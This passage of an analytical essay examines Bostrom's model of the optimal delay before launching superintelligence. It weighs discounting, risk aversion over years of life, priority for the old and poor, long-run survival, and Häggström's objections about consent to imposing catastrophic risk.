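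The effect of discounting reverses when q₁/q₀ equals 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r. If research removes 10 percent of the risk a year, discounting favours an earlier launch once life after the launch is more than 23 percent better than life before it. If research removes 1 percent a year, life after the launch has to be about 3.4 times as good. When research is this slow, the choice is closer to one between launching now and never launching, and discounting mainly favours protecting the life people already have.

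Better life after the launch can shorten the wait only so far. Suppose that life is so good that the years before it hardly count. People then want the highest discounted chance of reaching it, which is

e^(-(m₀ + ρ)t) × (1 − p)

This has the same form as Binder's probability of long-run survival, with m₀ + ρ in place of the background hazard, because some people die during the wait and the rest discount the delay. By his rule, people should stop waiting when

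p = (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

With a 3 percent discount rate and research that removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the highest launch risk worth accepting for an infinitely good life is 0.055/0.160, or about 34 percent. Someone facing a 50 percent risk should therefore wait 3.6 years even for an infinitely good life, only about half a year less than for a life ten times as good as today's. If research removed half the risk each year, the limit would be 7 percent. If it removed only 1 percent a year, the limit would be 85 percent, and a sufficiently good life would justify launching at once despite the 50 percent risk.

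### Risk aversion over years of life

So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as 35 times as valuable as a life of 40 years. Bostrom doubts that people value their lives this way. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them immediately on tails, which suggests that people value the years they already expect more than the extra ones.

He models this by giving x years of life a value proportional to x^(1−γ). The curvature γ applies here to years of life, whereas in Jones's model it applies to consumption. His middle value, 0.26, comes from studies of how people value different lengths of life. At that value, a person would accept the doubling gamble if it had at least a 60 percent chance of success. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 93 percent.

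Risk aversion has a moderate effect on timing. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, it lengthens the wait in the example from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from 25 to 21 percent. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, risk aversion changes the answer from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results.

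That conclusion depends on the range of γ he tests, 0.15 to 0.35. A person who would demand a 90 percent chance of success before gambling their life to double it has a γ of about 0.85. For that person, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice is 42 percent instead of 97. Many people might well be that cautious with their own lives.

### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

The average death rate hides a conflict between people with different life expectancies over when to launch. Suppose one person can expect to live eight more years and another sixty, and each faces a constant death rate. If the launch risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, with no discounting, the first should want to launch today and the second should want to wait almost 13 years.

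If half the population were young and half old, the delay that maximised total life expectancy would be about 2.9 years. That is closer to the delay the old would choose than to the one the young would, because the old lose more from each year of waiting. If society counted a year of life for the old twice as much as a year for the young, the best delay would fall to about 1.1 years.

A prioritarian rule gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours earlier launch dates, because the sick have less time to wait and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. In the example, with a 3 percent discount rate, a person who expects life to become twice as good should wait 6.7 years. Someone whose present life is half as good as that person's, but who would reach the same quality of life after the launch, should wait about 5 years. Average remaining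 life expectancy is also lower in poor countries than in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations, so people there have less time to wait.

Giving priority to the poor supports launching sooner only if they would share the benefits. A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that new treatments might go to a small elite. If a successful launch extended life to 1,400 years for only 1 percent of people and left the rest with 40, average life expectancy would rise only to about 54 years. The now-or-never threshold would then fall from 97 to 25 percent, and the other 99 percent of people would still face the risk without gaining any years.

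People also disagree about who is worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, since they could die in a failed launch before reaching a normal lifespan, and the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because old age seems unattractive largely because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might remedy. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but a patient who values the next year highly may not value the next thousand years proportionally.

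### One research programme, two yardsticks

If the measure is humanity's long-run survival, ordinary deaths during the wait hardly matter, because new generations replace the people who die. The background hazard is then the only reason to limit the delay.

Take the same research programme once more, with a launch risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and no discounting:

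| Launch date | Launch risk | People now alive who die first | Expected remaining life | Probability of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 0% | 700 years | 50% |
| In 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 years | 81% |
| In 20 years | 6% | 39% | 813 years | 92% |
| In 38 years | 0.9% | 61% | 561 years | 95% |

As before, the best launch date is 9.4 years away for existing people and 38 years away for long-run survival. Launching today is a mistake by both measures, and they differ only on whether to wait beyond the first decade. Waiting from year 9.4 to year 20 reduces existing people's life expectancy by about 11 percent and raises the probability of survival by 11 percentage points. Waiting another 18 years reduces their life expectancy much more and raises the probability of survival by only about 3 points. Someone who gives weight to both measures could therefore reasonably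 choose a date near the middle.

The disagreement persists even when the technology looks fairly safe. If the launch risk started at 5 percent, launching at once would be best for existing people, while waiting about 16 years would be best by the measure of long-run survival. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

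### A risk to everyone or certain death for most

Bostrom notes that the launch risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One reader of the paper inferred from this that if a 1,400-year life justifies a 97 percent risk of killing everyone, it also justifies a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives that life to the other 3 percent.

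Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to prefer the second bargain, though most people would find it horrifying. Its survivors could carry on, whereas the first bargain would probably leave nobody. The reader concluded that a person who rejects the certain deaths should reject the shared risk too. The argument also applies to lower risks. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the model for existing people is when the risk is still 32 percent.

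Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting a technology advance is not, and that a lottery would leave people with radically unequal lives even if everyone had equal chances beforehand.

Those are good reasons to think the lottery is worse in some respects than the shared risk, so someone could reject the lottery and accept the shared risk without contradiction. But they rest on rights and fairness, which a total of expected life-years leaves out. If rights and fairness can rule out the lottery, they might also rule out imposing a large risk of death on billions of people who have not agreed to it.

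### Whether each generation would postpone again

If only the welfare of existing people counts, the group being counted changes each year as people are born and die. Recalculating the delay for each new group does not lead to endless postponement in the basic model, because the recommended wait gets shorter as the launch risk falls.

The wait could still be very long, though not endless, if the people in charge were always young. Bostrom does not calculate this effect. If every decision rested with people whose death rate was 0.1 percent a year, barely above the rate after a successful launch, another year of waiting would add very little to their risk of death. They should therefore wait until the launch risk is below 0.3 percent. In the example, that takes about 50 years instead of 9.4, and about 71 percent of the people alive at the start would die before the launch.

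### What people want for their children and for humanity

Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's paper, objected that existing people want more than years of good life for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A measure that omits these wishes does not represent existing people very well, even if nobody else's interests count.

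The paper considers concern for relatives. Grandparents may favour delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but the grandchildren may favour speed for the sake of their grandparents, and Bostrom thinks that the two roughly cancel out. This works for people already alive, but a wish to have grandchildren some day, or for humanity to continue, has no opposing wish to offset it. In reply to Kulveit, Bostrom said that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he had set aside.

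People disagree about how strong that wish is. One commenter argued that it is weak, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. This commenter suggested that politicians would be appalled by the prospect of universal infertility even if it harmed nobody's health.

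Concern for future generations does not have to be strong to change the best launch date. A reader who rebuilt Bostrom's basic model asked how long people could wait if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, purely self-interested people should wait 8 months and can then expect to live about 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that, leaving them 1,008 years, could wait 11 years. The launch risk would then be about 6 percent, down from 19 percent at 8 months. They can wait this long because life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximises it. This matters more for policy than the dispute over surveys, since even people who put their own lives first by a wide margin could favour a delay of a decade.

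### Häggström's objections

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes several of the same complaints about the focus on people alive today and on their well-being instead of their preferences. He also calls Bostrom's statement that his paper leaves the impersonal view for future work "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if a catastrophe might come before the rest is written.

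Responding to similar complaints from readers, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the existing-people stance all things considered. He sees it as a possible component of a more plausible view, and thinks that complicated ethical questions may have to be worked out one part at a time. That is a reasonable defence of the tables, which state their assumptions. It is a less convincing defence of the comparison with surgery, because the paper's conclusion calls this "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that the analogy depends on whose interests count.

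Häggström is especially troubled that an immediate launch is sometimes optimal in the models at a risk of 95 percent. This happens only if research never makes the launch safer and people do not discount the future. In the same case, but with a 3 percent discount rate and life no better after the launch, it is optimal never to launch.

Häggström also objects that nobody has asked most of the world about superintelligence, whereas a heart patient decides whether to have the operation. This objection does not depend on any of these numbers. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects ordinary people would find it absurd to risk an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

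Bostrom answered a related objection by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a choice whoever ought to make it. That is true, but such an analysis does not give anyone the right to choose for everyone else. Requiring consent would not settle the launch date either, because an informed majority could vote to launch sooner. A long delay also harms people, so by the same standard it would need their agreement. In the example above, 61 percent of people now alive would die during a 38-year wait, so a majority who cared only about their own years of life would have good reason to vote against it.
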